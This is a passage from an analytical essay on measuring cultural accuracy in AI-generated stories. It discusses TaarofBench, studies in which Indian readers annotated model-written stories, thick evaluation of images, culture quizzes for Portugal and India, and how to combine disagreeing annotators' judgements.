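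Despite this example, the dimensions can still be useful for stories about Iran. If junior characters deferred to senior ones more often across hundreds of these stories than in stories about Sweden, that would still be a difference in power distance. But the coders would have to know which refusals and concessions were ritual before they counted them.

### Testing models and people on taarof

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench to find out whether models know when taarof is appropriate. It contains 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts, payments and compliments. Each scenario gives the place, the two roles, some background, the first speaker's words and the expected kind of reply. Taarof is expected in 70 per cent of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. The researchers took the expected replies from 15 academic and cultural references, and five native Persian speakers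 reviewed them.

Many of the scenarios are close copies of others, so they are less varied than readers would expect from their number. The researchers wrote 100 and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. That would make 300, which doesn't match the published total, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They wrote free-form replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies. Eleven native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family background in the language) and 11 non-Iranians responded to 30 of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the expectation when the scenarios were in English.

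| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The difference between native speakers and non-Iranians is strong evidence that people need to know a particular convention to interpret such exchanges, even though the groups were small. The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. A model that always accepted offers directly would score well where taarof was out of place, so the models' high scores there are not evidence that they understood it.

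Native speakers also failed to give the expected reply almost one time in five. Some may have made mistakes, but others may have given replies that many Iranians would accept. As Geertz would expect, the convention allows more than one reply.

All the models did better when the scenarios were in Persian. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, while Dorna, the model with extra Persian training, gained only 11 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to the three larger models. On value questionnaires, by contrast, naming a country had changed models' answers more than using its language did. The models had probably learned taarof from Persian conversations and used it mainly when writing Persian. If so, a model's English story set in Tehran may lack conventions that the same model follows in Persian.

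Polite Guard, a program that measures general politeness, rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but in scenarios that called for taarof, only 41.7 per cent of the model's replies met the expectation. In one typical failure, the model thanked a colleague who offered some lunch and said it would love to try some. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better, but an analyst who relied on a general politeness rating could still miss such errors.

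Even a reply that meets the expectation may do so for the wrong reason. In a restaurant scenario, a woman tells a friend that it is her turn to pay. Under taarof, the friend should insist on paying, whether the friend is a man or a woman. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that in Iranian culture the man customarily pays. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both did better when the other person was a woman. GPT-4o scored 43.6 per cent with women and 30.9 per cent with men. Such replies resemble Ryle's twitch, which looks the same as a wink. Someone who checks only whether the character insisted on paying will mistake a stereotype for knowledge of taarof.

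Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, which raised its score in scenarios that called for taarof from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent. Its score in the other scenarios also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. The trained model came close to the native speakers' 81.8 per cent, but this does not show that it handles taarof as well as they do, because it had learned from the researchers' own expectations and answered a different selection of scenarios, each of which required only one reply.

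These results show that an emic category can be quantified. The measurement relies on native speakers and written sources to establish what counts as correct, and it covers only one convention. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench is too narrow for assessing cultural alignment in general. That is fair, since a model could handle taarof perfectly and still write about Iran in stereotypes.

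### What Indian writers left out

TaarofBench concerns texts by models, but models also influence what people write about their own culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes a study in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. They described their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose one task for each layer of Hofstede's onion, and the email was meant to bring out values.

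They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which proposed up to ten words at a time. Among the Indians, 24 wrote alone and 36 with suggestions. There were 29 Americans in each group. In the essays written with suggestions, GPT-4o supplied about 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'.

Indian and American essays became more alike with the suggestions. Their average similarity, calculated from embeddings, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The Indians' assisted essays moved towards the Americans' unassisted ones by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the reverse. Both shifts are small. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the result, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

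Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent on the unassisted essays to 83.5 per cent on the assisted ones. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, which is not much better than always guessing "Indian" (55 per cent). The email task was not about food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed the writers' style as well as their topics. Grammar corrections probably do not explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both countries' essays.

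The lost details are easiest to see in two essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. The participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. The participant with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes, presents, oil lamps, freshly painted houses and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", but did not mention worship. Likewise, a participant without suggestions described preparing chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One with suggestions praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

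The researchers give examples of these losses but do not count them, so it is unclear how common they were. Different people wrote the essays in each pair, and some may be less religious or less interested in cooking. But the kind of change fits what GPT-4o suggested. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival. Most writers chose something else, so the suggestions may have influenced how people described Diwali more than whether they chose it.

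The Diwali essay written with AI leaves out the goddess and the cows, which a Hindu reader may notice immediately. Coding the two essays for individualism would not reveal this omission. Both mention the family, and the one written with AI adds gatherings and presents, so a coder might even find it more collectivist. Hofstede's other five dimensions don't cover the goddess or the cows either.

### Thick evaluation

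Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, apply Ryle's distinction to testing AI. Thin evaluation means checking what anyone can observe in an output, such as whether a landmark has the right shape, while thick evaluation means judging what the output means to the people it depicts. The researchers held workshops with 11 participants from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India to find out how people make such judgements.

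Before the workshops, the participants suggested scenes from their own cultures. The researchers had a model generate the images. Each participant commented on them individually, and then the group discussed them for about four hours. The researchers wanted the participants to define a good representation themselves, so they did not provide a definition.

The researchers grouped the participants' judgements into five categories. The table adds a possible counterpart for each in a text.

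| Category | Example from the workshops | Possible counterpart in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong form. | A khakhra comes soft and steaming from the pan. |
| Missingness | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach. | An account of Diwali leaves out the worship. |
| Specificity | Women meant to be Pakistani wear clothes that look Arab. | A family in Ahmedabad could live anywhere in India. |
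| Coherence | Women at a press club, where they would go to protest, look dressed for a picnic. | A professor in Iran invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner. |
| Connotation | All the Pakistani men have beards. | Daughters in stories about India always obey. |

The Thanksgiving dinner comes from TaarofBench itself, even though native speakers reviewed it. Thin evaluation is enough for an image of the Lotus Tower, because there is only one tower and anybody can compare the image with a photograph. The images of bearded Pakistani men are harder to judge. No single image is wrong, since many Pakistani men have beards, but the participants felt that the set as a whole repeated a Western stereotype.

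Participants from the same country disagreed with one another. Some Pakistanis wanted fewer women in traditional clothes, so that the country would look modern, while others thought those clothes represented more women. One participant suggested that one image in four could show a woman in a more modern setting. Others disagreed about whether images of a city should include its stray cats and electricity poles. Some participants could not explain their objections and said only that an image had a certain "vibe". An analyst who asks Pakistanis what an image means will therefore get several answers, some of them hard to put into words.

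Qadri and colleagues studied only images, and they leave open how such evaluations should work for text. All five categories have plausible counterparts in text, but some need adjusting. An image of a woman has to show her in some kind of clothing, whereas a story need not mention her clothes. A missing beach therefore means little in one short story about the Sri Lankan coast, but more if it is missing from fifty. Texts also raise questions that the categories do not clearly cover, such as whether the narrator approves of the obedient daughter, so a reviewer can use the list as a reminder of what to look for but not as a complete checklist.

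The study also did not test whether thick evaluation leads to better decisions than thin evaluation. The workshops produced objections that a checklist of landmarks would have missed, which is a good reason to hold them. But they took a lot of time for a small number of images, and the researchers accept that the method is hard to use on a large scale.

### Why outside categories are still useful

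Hofstede's defenders can reply that he never designed the dimensions to interpret texts. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* quotes his definition of culture as a shared mental programming that sets one group of people apart from another. A scale for comparing societies does not have to explain what a cup of coffee means. This is a good defence of Hofstede, but it does not help an analyst who uses country scores to interpret a single dialogue.

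A better reply is that emic readings are hard to compare. A reader who knows taarof well still cannot say whether stories about Iran are more deferential than stories about Japan. To compare them, an analyst needs a category that applies to both countries, even if it is much narrower than power distance. Ritual refusal might be one. The models in Sadr and colleagues' study did best on gifts, and the researchers suggest this is because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse gifts at first. Pike regarded etic and emic descriptions as complementary, and used etic categories as a way into an unfamiliar culture.

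Outsiders can also notice what members of a culture take for granted. LibreTexts' *Two Views of Culture* warns that researchers who study their own culture may overlook what seems self-evident to them. Mostowlansky and Rota describe an example from the anthropologist Marvin Harris. Farmers in southern India said that they treated and fed male and female calves equally, but statistics showed that the males were much more likely to die. The farmers said this was because males are weaker. Harris concluded that the farmers were starving the males, because they had no use for them and their religion forbade slaughter.

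The calves are good evidence that insiders' accounts can be incomplete, but they do not support Hofstede's dimensions in particular, because Harris relied on counts of dead animals and not on a value survey. Comparing texts can also show what insiders overlook. A reader from Ahmedabad might notice only the khakhra in a story and find nothing remarkable in a father's decision about his daughter's job. If fathers made such decisions in 70 of 100 stories about India and two of 100 about Sweden, the analyst could show the reader the figures and ask whether the 70 seemed right.

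Categories applied from outside a culture also miss things. Pike regarded them as the emic categories of scientists, who belong to a culture too. For instance, the VSM 2013 question about having two bosses makes most sense to people who work in large organisations. Hofstede's original questions also missed long-term orientation, which researchers found only through a Chinese questionnaire.

Pike's advice to combine the two kinds of description can work as a procedure. Suppose an analyst collects 100 stories about Iran and 100 about Sweden in which a host offers a guest something to eat or drink. The guest refuses the first offer in 60 of the Iranian stories and 10 of the Swedish ones. Iranian readers then judge that 50 of their 60 refusals are taarof and 10 are sincere, while Swedish readers judge all 10 of theirs to be sincere. Guests in the two sets are therefore equally willing to accept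 hospitality, although an analyst using only the first count would have reported that Iranian guests reject it six times as often.

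## Choosing local experts and collecting their judgements

In the example of the 100 Iranian stories, Iranian readers decided which refusals were sincere, so the result is only as reliable as their judgements. An analyst's choice of readers and questions can change the results, just as the choice of constants and prompts can change a model's survey scores.

### Who counts as a local expert

A local expert is a person qualified to judge texts about a culture by having lived in it, studied it, or both. Researchers apply this idea in very different ways. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers marked errors in chatbot replies about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For *Jury Duty* (2026), annotators rated AI-generated images. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of how well models understand Indian culture. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues surveyed the public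 in 13 countries for *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026). The table compares the people these researchers accepted with those in Bhagat and colleagues' study of Indian stories.

| Project | Who qualified | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Bhagat and colleagues | Residents of a region who speak its language natively | 108 people from 71 regions of India |
| *JuICE* | People who have spent at least half their lives in the country and know its language and English well | 44 people, mostly from universities |
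| *Jury Duty* | Fluent speakers who identify with the culture and spend ten hours a week or more on the country's social media | 10 people aged 24 to 30 |
| OpenAI | Native-level speakers with expertise in a subject | 261 journalists, scholars, artists and others |
| van Liemt and colleagues | Adult residents able to answer in the survey's language | 5,629 people |

Each definition includes people whom another would exclude. A 40-year-old who left Bangladesh at 21 could have judged Bangladeshi texts for *JuICE*. The criteria for *Jury Duty* do not include residence, so a fluent speaker who grew up in Toronto might have qualified. Someone who had moved to Brazil a year earlier and learned Portuguese could have answered van Liemt and colleagues' survey.

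A reader who lives in the right city may still not know the customs of the community in a story. One of Bhagat and colleagues' participants objected to Kashi Yatra, a wedding ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce worldly life, because it is not a ritual "in our culture". Kashi Yatra is a familiar part of Tamil Brahmin weddings, so the comment may be right about the participant's own community but not about a Brahmin family living nearby. An analyst therefore needs to know a reader's religion, caste and class where these are relevant to the story, and the request for the story should also specify the community.

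Like Hofstede's IBM sample, several of these groups are narrow. The people who helped Bhagat and colleagues define their categories came from one academic institution and were about 24 years old on average. Of the ten South Korean readers for *JuICE*, eight were under 25 and nine were women, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi readers were men. The researchers acknowledge that their readers may overrepresent the errors that young, educated people notice. *Jury Duty* deliberately used a narrow age range so that differences between generations would not affect the ratings. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but it excludes people old enough to remember, for example, a wedding in 1970.

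OpenAI's experts include a chess grandmaster, a Gujarati heritage curator and a Telugu screenwriter who has acted in more than 750 films. They can write questions that most residents could not, but expertise in one field does not mean someone knows what a shopkeeper's family eats for breakfast. For the story of Nisha and the letter from Mumbai, the most useful readers would be people from shopkeeping families in Ahmedabad, including both daughters and fathers, who may see Nisha's obedience differently.

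### Whether only members can judge

The taarof experiment, in which native Persian speakers did far better than non-Iranians, gives some support to the idea that only members of a culture can judge texts about it. Where members live also matters. *SeeGULL* (2023) is the collection of national stereotypes that Bhatt and colleagues compared with the markers in their stories. People living in a region judged stereotypes about it, as did people who identified with the region but lived in North America. The two groups differed over which stereotypes were prevalent, as the researchers had expected. They suggest, for example, that only Indians abroad may know the stereotype that Indians smell of curry, but may not know the stereotypes people in India have about one another's regions. Neither group is wrong, because each reports on the place where it lives. Developers of a chatbot that writes for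 both audiences need readers from both.

Native speakers and models also notice different kinds of error. *JuICE* separates thin errors, such as false facts and grammatical slips, from thick ones, which depend on context, tone or connotation. Thick errors made up 46.5 per cent of the errors that native speakers found, compared with 39.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0 per cent for GPT-5.1. One thick error was in an Indonesian story that used the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate a sudden smell of jasmine with spirits and death. The comparison somewhat favours the native speakers, because an error entered the data only if they agreed on it. No foreigners took part, so the comparison also cannot show whether they would have missed the problem with the jasmine.

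Outsiders can check many faults once a member of the culture has pointed them out. A participant in Bhagat and colleagues' study objected to a story that praised the agricultural prosperity of Latur, a district prone to drought, and anyone could test that objection against rainfall records. These checks are needed because some objections are disputable. Another participant said that a boy could not ride a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur because there is no desert there, though guidebooks often call Jodhpur the gateway to the Thar Desert.

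Nobody appears to have compared scholars and ordinary residents as readers of the same AI-generated stories. Residents do catch some errors that might seem to need a historian. In one story the emperor Ashoka defeats King Kharavela, and a reader pointed out that Kharavela ruled much later. Scholars are more useful for questions that nobody can answer from personal experience alone, such as how often daughters in shopkeeping families turn down jobs in other cities.

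The claim that only members of a culture can judge is therefore too strong, but members are hard to replace for noticing problems. Their reasons matter as much as their verdicts, because reasons allow someone else to check the verdicts.

### Letting readers define the faults

TALES, a study by Bhagat and colleagues, is a good model for collecting such judgements. The researchers began without fixed categories. They held hour-long focus groups with nine people, three at a time, and surveyed another 15 individually. The participants read English stories by GPT-4 about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in their own regions. They highlighted whatever seemed inaccurate or out of place and explained why. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague then labelled the comments independently, met weekly to compare their labels, and grouped 18 initial labels into seven categories.

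| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A custom, object or belief is wrong. | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka, although serving meat there would violate religious custom. |
| Unlikely scenario | An event is possible but implausible by local norms. | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a single wedding. |
| Cliché | A detail is stereotypical or romanticised. | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee. |
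| Oversimplification | A vague description replaces a specific one. | A meal includes "Kolkata fish curry", though no single dish has that name. |
| Factual error | Reference works can refute a statement. | A character visits a market in Guntur that does not exist. |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | Spelling, grammar or word choice is wrong. | An aunt is called "Phuphaji", which means the husband of one's father's sister. |
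| Logical error | The plot contradicts itself or makes no sense. | Maya goes to the local temple and meets its priest, Father Thomas. |

The categories overlap more than their names suggest. The error about Father Thomas counts as logical, but to notice it a reader has to know that a priest with that name would belong to a church. The mistake about Phuphaji counts as linguistic, although it concerns kinship. An analyst therefore could not get a purely cultural count just by leaving out the last two categories.

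Clichés are difficult for a different reason, because a clichéd detail can be accurate. Many South Indians drink filter coffee, and the participant who objected to this detail said only that many others prefer tea. One participant said of such details, "I would say the writer is not from India." That impression may be fair, but it is hard to measure. For *InsideOut* (2025), two expert annotators judged whether AI-written interview scripts took an insider's or an outsider's point of view, and they agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.60).

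### From the onion to 540 stories

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues wrote 12 story requests based on the layers of Hofstede's onion. In a request about symbols, a character goes to a local market, and in one about heroes, a teenager has a school project on a legendary figure. For rituals, a tourist joins a family's traditions. For values, a young person is torn between a traditional value and a personal desire, as Nisha is. This is a good use of Hofstede's theory because it ensures a range of topics without using his country scores.

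The requests also influence what readers find. A request for a story about a tourist encourages a model to choose picturesque customs and explain them, so any clichés are partly due to the request. A request for a conflict between tradition and desire cannot show how often a model would invent such a conflict unprompted. Because each request named only a place, a model might also choose a Brahmin wedding for a story set in a Muslim reader's town, and the reader might flag rituals that were accurate for the family in the story.

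The 108 readers came through AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which had tested their language skills in several rounds of interviews. They trained for an hour and answered questions to show that they understood the categories. Each then received five stories of about 1,000 words, set in the place they knew best and written by five of the six models. Some were in English and some in the reader's own language. Each reader earned ₹1,000 for two hours' work. The total of ₹108,000, a little over US$1,200, was more than 200 times what Asseri and Asseri paid for JEV's 288,000 survey answers.

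The readers used span annotation, marking the exact words that showed a problem and giving each a category and a reason. In Nisha's story, a reader might highlight "soft and steaming from the pan", choose "cultural inaccuracy" and write that families do not cook khakhra fresh for breakfast. Someone who has never been to Gujarat can look up that claim, but could not check a score of three out of five for authenticity. Bhagat and colleagues also asked for an overall rating, from 1 to 5, of how relatable each story was.

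### What the readers found

The readers made 2,925 annotations, an average of 5.42 faults per story, and found at least one fault in 88 per cent of the stories. Relatively few of the faults were plain cultural mistakes. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in the English stories, but they averaged only 0.8 per story.

In languages with little text for models to learn from, such as Gujarati and Telugu, faults of all kinds were about four times as frequent as in English, but cultural inaccuracies were less frequent, at 0.4 per story. The language was much worse, but the stories also contained fewer cultural details to get wrong. Counting only cultural inaccuracies would therefore make these stories look better than the English ones, despite their having more faults overall.

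Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants typically had one more fault than stories set in cities of a million or more, and the increase was largest for cultural inaccuracies and factual errors. Models were probably trained on less text about the smaller places.

Bhagat and colleagues based questions on the marked faults to test whether the models simply lacked the knowledge. One story was marked for placing a statue of the warrior Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, so the question is where in Manipur the statue stands. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 1,683 remained after 61 people had checked and corrected them. The models averaged 77 per cent on the English questions, and each model scored between 71 and 87 per cent even on those based on its own mistakes.

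The researchers conclude that the models often have the knowledge but fail to use it when they write. That is plausible, but answering the questions is easier than writing a story. Of the English questions, 43 per cent were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a model could guess some of the answers. Each question also points to the one detail that matters, whereas a model writing a story has to get dozens of details right without a reminder.

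### Why the measure changes the ranking

Bhagat and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 list the culturally specific items in each story, such as dishes, clothes, festivals and kinship terms. They then calculated what share of these items the readers had marked as wrong.

| Model | Faults per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items wrong | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
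| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama has the fewest faults per story, but it drops to fourth place when the models are ranked by the share of cultural items they got wrong, and Gemini moves up to first. Both got about 3.9 cultural items wrong per story, but Gemini included nearly twice as many items (87.1 against 45.7), so its error rate was about 4.5 per cent and Llama's was about 8.6 per cent.

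Counting faults favours stories with few details. If Nisha ate "breakfast" instead of khakhra and opened "the shop" in an unnamed town, readers would have less to fault. Using the share of items that are wrong corrects for this, but a model could lower that share by adding details that are hard to get wrong, such as saris and tea. The item counts are also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 searched for each type of item separately and could have counted a bridal sari under both clothing and social practices.

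The readers' ratings clearly favour Gemini. Across all stories, however, the number of faults correlated only weakly with relatability (−0.27), accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation. A story can be free of mistakes and still feel unfamiliar to the people it is about, so it makes sense to ask readers for an overall rating as well as having them mark faults.

### What the 88 per cent leaves open

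The 108 readers judged five stories each, so each of the 540 stories apparently had only one reader. We therefore don't know whether a second person from the same town would have marked the same faults. The stories averaged 5.42 faults each, but 12 per cent had none. If the faults had been spread randomly, fewer than 1 per cent would have had none. Either some stories were much worse than others or some readers were much stricter, and it is hard to tell which with only one reader per story.

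The instructions encouraged strictness by telling readers that AI systems had written the stories and asking for "any and all comments" about things that stood out. A reader who objects to one sentence in 20, for whatever reason, would mark something in 87 per cent of 40-sentence stories, but would mark only two sentences per story on average. The average of 5.42 faults is therefore better evidence of a real problem than the 88 per cent.

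Bhagat and colleagues report no human-written stories for comparison. A novelist from Delhi who set a story in Guntur would make mistakes too, and a reader might object to filter coffee in a story by a writer from Chennai. A researcher could mix in stories by local writers without telling readers which they are. If readers marked two faults per story in those and 5.4 in the models' stories, the models would account for the other 3.4. If they marked five in the local writers' stories, the faults they marked would reflect their own judgements more than the models' writing.

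*JuICE* avoids some of these problems. Two native speakers read each reply separately and then checked each other's marks, and the researchers kept only the errors both agreed on. The readers explained each error in their own words, and the finer categories came later. A model corrected the grammar before anyone read the replies, so that language errors would not dominate.

The last step did not work well in Bengali, where plain language errors still made up 60 per cent of what people found. The researchers suggest that such errors may have distracted readers from subtler ones. If so, deleting the language errors from the results afterwards will not help, because the readers have already missed the subtler errors. A native speaker should edit the text before it goes to the cultural readers.

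Span annotation also makes omissions hard to record, because a reader cannot highlight words that are missing. Bhagat and colleagues' categories do not include omissions. *JuICE* has a category for missing context, but the reader still has to attach it to words in the text. In a scene at a sports bar in Seoul, for example, an annotation marks the word "soda", since people there would normally drink beer during a big football match. An account of Diwali that leaves out worship may not contain a suitable word to mark.

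### Questions written from inside Portuguese culture

Local experts can also write the test instead of marking the answers. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, António Branco and colleagues object that many cultural tests reuse one set of questions for every country. This can produce absurd results, such as a question about what people in China eat for Thanksgiving. Branco and colleagues give question writers 15 rules but no definition of culture, so that the writers decide for themselves what belongs to it. The main rules are these:

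- The question has one short, factual answer.
- Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer.
- The question does not mention Portugal and avoids proper names.
- The answer differs from the one people would give in other Portuguese-speaking countries.
- Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models get it wrong.

Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote candidate questions for the Tuguesice-PT test, and a separate team checked them. The final test has 327 questions. One example of an acceptable question is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" The answer is 1910 in Portugal, but Brazil became a republic in 1889. For comparison, the researchers also adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, one of the tests they criticise.

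Each model answered the questions first without any added instruction, and then with an instruction to answer as someone born and raised in Portugal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models. Gervásio is a version of Llama trained further on Portuguese from Portugal.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD questions, alone | BLEnD questions, with instruction |
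|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Gemini could evidently answer most of the questions correctly, since one instruction more than doubled its score. Without the instruction, it had no cue to answer for Portugal. Branco and colleagues treat the low scores without the instruction as a lack of alignment with Portuguese culture, but those scores measure which country a model defaults to. That default matters to Portuguese users, who rarely say where they live when they ask a question. The instruction made little difference to the BLEnD questions because those usually name the country already.

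The results for Gervásio fit this reading. Without the instruction, it beat Llama by 14 points, but with the instruction it scored slightly lower. On these questions, the extra training seems to have taught the model to assume a Portuguese context more than it added knowledge about Portugal.

The insider's point of view affects only the choice of topics, because the rules exclude any question on which Portuguese people might disagree. For example, the requirement that answers be factual rules out asking whether a daughter should follow her father's wishes. The test can show whether a model correctly answers questions about what Portuguese schoolchildren learn, but not how it would portray a Portuguese family.

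OpenAI's IndQA allows longer answers. Its experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages and listed what a good answer to each should include or avoid, with points for each item. A model grades answers against these lists. This makes the experts' judgement reusable, but only for answers they could foresee. For example, an expert writing criteria for a story about a family in Ahmedabad would probably not think to forbid hot khakhra.

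OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, and warns that this may disadvantage its models in comparisons with others. Branco and colleagues' rule about ChatGPT has a similar effect. So neither test can show how often models fail on ordinary questions about a culture.

### What people say is important in their culture

Van Liemt and colleagues' survey of 13 countries included an open question about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" people considered most important. The April 2026 study *Cultural Authenticity* uses the answers from nine of those countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and values. The researchers then used 85 different requests to have Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country's culture, and compared how often each category appeared.

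On average, architecture and physical spaces received 45 per cent of the labels for people's answers, customs 14 per cent, cuisine 7 per cent, values and norms slightly less, and religious rituals 3 per cent. The models covered the categories much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States. Gemini showed no such trend.

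The large share for architecture depends partly on the labelling. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, and the model labelled the answer only as architecture, though the respondent may well have been thinking of worship. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and found the labels 97 per cent accurate, but "architecture" would count as accurate for a temple in this check, because a temple is a building.

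Local people's answers about what matters also depend on how the question is put, as happens with value surveys. In another part of the same survey, van Liemt and colleagues asked people which three of 19 identities were most important when they thought about culture. Religion or tradition came first, chosen by 48 per cent, followed by family with 39 per cent. The list did not include buildings, while the open question had mentioned artifacts first.

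The sample is also less representative than its size suggests. Van Liemt and colleagues call it nationally representative, but their table of participants shows nobody over 34 in the Nigerian sample and nobody over 44 in the Indonesian one. They weighted the data to match each population, but weighting cannot make up for age groups that are missing entirely.

*Cultural Authenticity* concludes that the models view cultures as tourists do, and infers from a correlation of about 0.97 between their errors that they share a bias. Neither conclusion is secure. People's own answers also include tourist symbols, such as the Eiffel Tower, the Berlin Wall, and "the baguette, the beret and snails". The correlation is high partly because the paper subtracts the same human figures from every model's results. If three models each gave all 11 categories about 9 per cent, they would all be about 36 points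 too low on architecture, and that one gap would make their errors look alike.

The survey still has an advantage over marking stories, because people described their culture before any model had suggested what to look at. Their answers are useful for choosing story topics and can reveal what is missing from a large collection. They are a poor standard for judging a single story, since a good story about Mexico does not have to devote half its length to buildings.

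### A questionnaire for Nisha's readers

An analyst with 30 stories about shopkeeping families in Ahmedabad could combine these methods. Two people from such families would read each story separately. Some of the stories would be by Gujarati writers, but the readers would not know which. The order of the questions matters, because readers who see a list of faults first will know what to look for.

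1. Before reading, what would you expect a story about a family like this to get right?
2. After a first reading, how familiar do the people and their lives seem, from 1 to 5?
3. On a second reading, which exact words seem wrong or out of place, and which seem especially true to life? Why?
4. What is missing that you would have expected?
5. Who makes the important decision in the story, does the story approve, and would it happen this way in a family you know?

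The first question records expectations before the text can influence them, which makes the fourth easier to answer. The third lets readers mark what a story gets right, so that the analyst can tell a story full of well-chosen details from an empty one. The last asks about values without mentioning power distance or individualism, and the analyst can code the answers on those dimensions later.

For Nisha's story, a reader would probably mark the khakhra in answer to the third question. In answer to the fifth, the reader might raise an objection that can't be tied to a single phrase, for example that a father like hers would first have sent an uncle to Mumbai to look at the office.

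## Combining judgements and using models as judges

Two people from shopkeeping families can read the same story about Nisha and disagree about whether it would happen that way in a family they know. An analyst who wants a single result has to combine their answers, and the rule for combining them can determine that result. Using a language model as the judge does not avoid the problem, because researchers can only check its verdicts against people's.

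### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose nine readers from Ahmedabad, six parents and three grown daughters, consider three possible objections to Nisha's story.

| Objection | Parents who agree (of 6) | Daughters who agree (of 3) | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families do not eat khakhra soft from the pan. | 6 | 3 | Upheld |
| The shop would already be open at breakfast time. | 2 | 1 | Rejected |
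| The daughter's silent obedience is a cliché. | 1 | 3 | Rejected |

A majority vote works well for the khakhra example. A third of each group objects to the opening hours, so some readers are probably mistaken or thinking of a different kind of shop. The analyst can treat this disagreement as error and check when such shops open.

The obedience is different, because all three daughters object and five of the six parents do not. The majority verdict would be the same without the daughters. If the nine readers judged 100 such stories in the same way, the study would report no clichés. With six daughters and three parents, it could report 100. The two groups seem to have different norms, so the analyst should report their answers separately.

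Majority labels can hide disagreement among raters, a common problem in research on offensive language. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that members of the group a statement targets often disagree with most of the people rating it. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) finds that in many of the eight rating tasks it covers, a significant proportion of raters agreed little with the majority label. It recommends publishing each rater's answers so that others can combine them differently.

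An analyst may not know in advance which groups matter. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters by how often they agreed with one another, and programs trained on these groups predicted ratings better than programs trained on majority labels. In the Ahmedabad example, this grouping might show that the real division is between people who have worked in another city and those who have not.

When there are too few readers to identify any groups, the disagreement is itself a result to report. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examines the 50 chatbot replies on which native Arabic annotators disagreed most. Each had received both a 1 (strongly inappropriate) and a 5 (fully appropriate). One request was for a story about an educated woman who splits her inheritance equally with her infant brother. Two annotators gave the story a 1 and the third gave it a 5, a split that the average of 2.3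 would hide. Islamic law normally gives a son twice a daughter's share, so an annotator could reject the story for breaking the rule or accept it as fiction about someone who does.
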